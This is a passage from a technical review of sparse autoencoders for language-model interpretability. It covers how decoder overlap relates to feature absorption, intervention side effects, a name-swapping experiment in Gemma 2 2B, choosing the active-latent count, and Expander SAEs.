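Lower coherence also did not always mean less absorption. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in the table, although their nearest-neighbour cosine was almost twice that of OrtSAE. They reconstructed the activations slightly less well. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, but the nearest-neighbour cosine rose to 0.57 and reconstruction was again worse. Anyone aiming to reduce absorption should measure it directly.

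### Coherence and the side effects of an intervention

Interpretability researchers also want to change one feature without changing the others. Adding δ to the value of feature j changes the activation vector by δw_j, which changes the tied reading of every other feature i by δ(w_i·w_j). The sum of the squares of these side effects, averaged over j, is δ²(n − 1) times the mean-square coherence.

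Miller and colleagues extend this calculation to the model's output. They assume that a matrix A turns feature values into token scores, so the correct probabilities are the softmax of Ax and the model's are the softmax of AWᵀWx. The proof takes four steps:

1. After the intervention, the readings are wrong by (WᵀW − I)(x + δe_j), where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere.
2. The squared length of this error is at most twice the part due to x plus twice the part due to δ.
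3. Multiplying by A increases the length of the error by a factor of at most ‖A‖, the largest singular value of A.
4. Softmax reduces the length of any difference by at least half.

Under the assumptions used earlier for average interference, with k random active features of variance σ², the squared error in the output probabilities, averaged over j, is at most

½‖A‖² (n − 1) × (mean-square coherence) × (kσ² + δ²)

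The kσ² term is the interference present without any intervention, and the δ² term comes from the intervention itself.

The theorem explains why coherence matters for interventions, but it predicts little at realistic sizes. For 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, (n − 1) times the mean-square coherence is 28.4 for random directions and at least 27.4 for any set of directions. The squared error between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so with k = 20 and σ = δ = 1 the bound is informative only if ‖A‖ is below about 0.08. The theorem also assumes a tied linear readout, while the SAE in the experiment has a separate encoder that keeps only the 20 largest values.

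### Swapping names in Gemma 2 2B

Miller and colleagues tested the idea by training a language model to work through a penalised SAE:

1. They took an existing SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and trained it further on mathematical word problems. They did this four times, with λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.
2. They inserted each SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, so that all information had to pass through it.
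3. They froze the decoder and trained the SAE's other weights, together with a low-rank adapter for the model's attention layers, on the same problems.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a test set of grade-school word problems, did not differ significantly between the four versions. It was just below the 66.5% to 77.7% that earlier work reported for 7-billion-parameter models trained on the same data.

For the interventions, they found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems about men. They put each name into each problem and tested replacing it with each of the 11 others, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests. Wherever the original name's latent fired, they set it to zero and added the new name's direction with a value of 200. They tried eight values from 10 to 500 and chose 200 because it almost always removed the old name.

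The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. In a separate example, replacing "Mike" with a latent for aquariums made the model write about "Aquaman", and it still gave the correct answer of 624 pages of letters a year.

Inserting the right name shows that the intended change worked, but not that everything else stayed the same. Two other measurements can reveal unintended changes. One is the share of the original answer's text that survives, in order, in the new answer. The other is the divergence between the distributions of active latents in the two answers, which is zero if they are identical.

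| λ | Share of text preserved | Divergence of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than none, but the two weaker ones did worse on both measures. Results for other concepts also varied. With five animals, the strongest penalty raised the share of text preserved from 0.761 to 0.819 and accuracy from 62.8% to 72.5%. With locations, the share preserved barely changed, but the divergence fell from 0.236 to 0.182. In Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties again made the new name appear more often.

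The evidence that penalties make interventions more effective is therefore better than the evidence that they reduce side effects. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the test of accuracy was easy, since changing a name should not affect the arithmetic. The strongest penalty also had a drawback, because the SAE used only about two-thirds as many latents as it did without a penalty.

### Decoder cosine as a guide to the active count

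Overlap can also help choose a setting without being part of the loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the mean absolute cosine between decoder columns to choose how many latents should be active, because having too few active latents causes mixing, which raises this mean.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger toy model, 50 perpendicular features occupied 100 dimensions and an average of 11 were active. Over five runs, the mean absolute cosine was lowest when the SAE also had 11 active latents. Selecting by reconstruction error would have given the wrong answer, because with only five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that used the true directions. They prove that when the active count is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of this error.

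The number of active latents at the start of training matters too. SAEs that started with 20 and decreased to 11 still found the true features, but those that started with two and increased to 11 did not fully recover.

The measure was less precise on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested how well a few latents could detect known concepts in over 100 probing tasks. As the number of active latents varied, the cosine had a clear minimum for Llama but was nearly flat over a wide range for layer 5 of Gemma. In both models, it rose steeply below about 200 active latents, and probing performance peaked near that point. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure alongside other tests, mainly to rule out counts that are too low.

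Miller and colleagues used an active count of only 20, so some of the overlap that their penalty removed may have been mixing that a higher count would have prevented. Penalising the cosines also makes them less useful for checking the active count, because they may then stay low even when the count is wrong.

### When overlap helps reconstruction

The toy features above were perpendicular, so any overlap between decoder columns was a mistake. If features are correlated, the best arrangement may itself have high coherence. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value x and share one dimension, with both weights equal to 1/√2. Each tied reading is then x/2 from the feature itself plus x/2 of interference from the other, which gives exactly x even though mutual coherence is 1.

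Prieto and colleagues show that this works whenever the feature values vary along at most d independent directions. The best linear map WᵀW then reproduces every input exactly, and the interference on each feature is proportional to that feature's value. The squared lengths of W's columns sum to d, compared with about n when every feature has a direction of length 1 and a ReLU removes the interference. Weight decay therefore favours the arrangement with helpful overlaps.

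They tested this on their word-occurrence data, using the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames poorly when each was the only word present, but much better in real passages. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The months formed a circle with no two perpendicular, yet a purely linear decoder explained 98% of their variance.

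These networks have tied weights and reconstruct word lists, so they are much simpler than language models. The effect also depends on how scarce dimensions are. With 12 synthetic features, the network used the correlated arrangement below six dimensions, formed opposite pairs from six to ten, and made the features perpendicular at 12. Clusters of related words weakened as the word network grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, but reappeared with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues cannot yet fully explain when each arrangement forms.

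### Overlap within a level of a hierarchy

Hierarchies give another reason to treat some overlaps differently from others. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes conditional orthogonality, in which features at different levels should be perpendicular but features at the same level may overlap. For example, "mammal" would be perpendicular to what distinguishes a pig from other mammals, but the directions for "pig" and "dog" could be similar.

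Absorption violates this arrangement because it puts the parent's direction into the child's latent. Penalizing every close pair corrects that error but also pushes siblings apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for C²R, which may suppress distinct features whose directions really overlap. Muchane and colleagues use a more selective penalty that applies only to the general latents and leaves the specific ones free to overlap.

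The evidence for conditional orthogonality comes from synthetic hierarchies and from the behaviour of MP-SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE described earlier. It does not show how much siblings overlap in a language model, so it supports leaving such overlaps alone more than encouraging them.

### What isolated interventions need

Helpful interference can still be a problem for isolated interventions, because it relies on features occurring together and an intervention deliberately breaks that pattern. In the example of two features in one dimension, adding 1 to the first feature alone raises both readings by 1/2. Neither feature can be changed without the other because of the same overlap that makes ordinary reconstruction exact.

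This is a good reason to want low overlap in the network, but penalising the SAE alone does not produce it. Later layers read the activations with their own vectors. If those vectors partly detect "Christmas" through the "December" direction, changing the SAE's decoder columns will not stop that. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model around the penalised dictionary, so their result applies to the adapted model, not the original Gemma.

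If the model's weights must stay fixed, another option is to choose a change to the activations that leaves a short list of other readings unchanged. In the earlier example, the writing directions are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.6) for "happy", with a tied readout. Adding (1, 0) raises "cat" by 1 and "happy" by 0.8, but adding (1, −4/3) raises "cat" by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. The second change is 5/3 times as long as the first, so it may disturb features that are not on the list. This method can protect at most d − 1 independent readings, and it requires knowing how the model reads them.

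### Low coherence by design

Restricting the form of the dictionary can keep overlaps small without penalising them. Mendoza-Smith's Expander SAEs do this with sparse decoder columns. Suppose each column has eight nonzero entries of equal size among 512 coordinates, and no two columns share more than one position. Then every absolute cosine between columns is at most 1/8, and the classical rule guarantees recovery of four active features. A dictionary can have up to 4,672 such columns. For 4,096 random directions, μ is typically about 0.23, so the rule guarantees recovery of only two.

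This restricts the directions the columns can take. A feature direction spread evenly over all 512 coordinates has a cosine of at most √(8/512) = 0.125 with any of them, so representing it takes many columns. Training the sizes of the entries allows more directions but weakens the guarantee, because two columns that put most of their weight on a shared position can be almost parallel.

### Choosing a target by purpose

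A sensible rule is to penalise an overlap only if it harms the intended use, and to measure that harm directly as the penalty increases.

| Purpose | What to reduce | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the features of an existing model | Mixing caused by the SAE, starting with the active count | When probing performance stops improving |
| Detecting general concepts reliably | Overlap between general latents and the specific ones that absorb them | When absorption stops falling, or dead latents or reconstruction error rise |
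| Changing one feature at a time | The effect of the change on readings that should stay the same | When side effects on the model's outputs are small enough |
| Guaranteeing recovery of any k features | Cumulative coherence | When the recovery condition holds for the required k |
| Reconstructing ordinary data | Reconstruction error, with no separate target for coherence | When error on new data stops falling |
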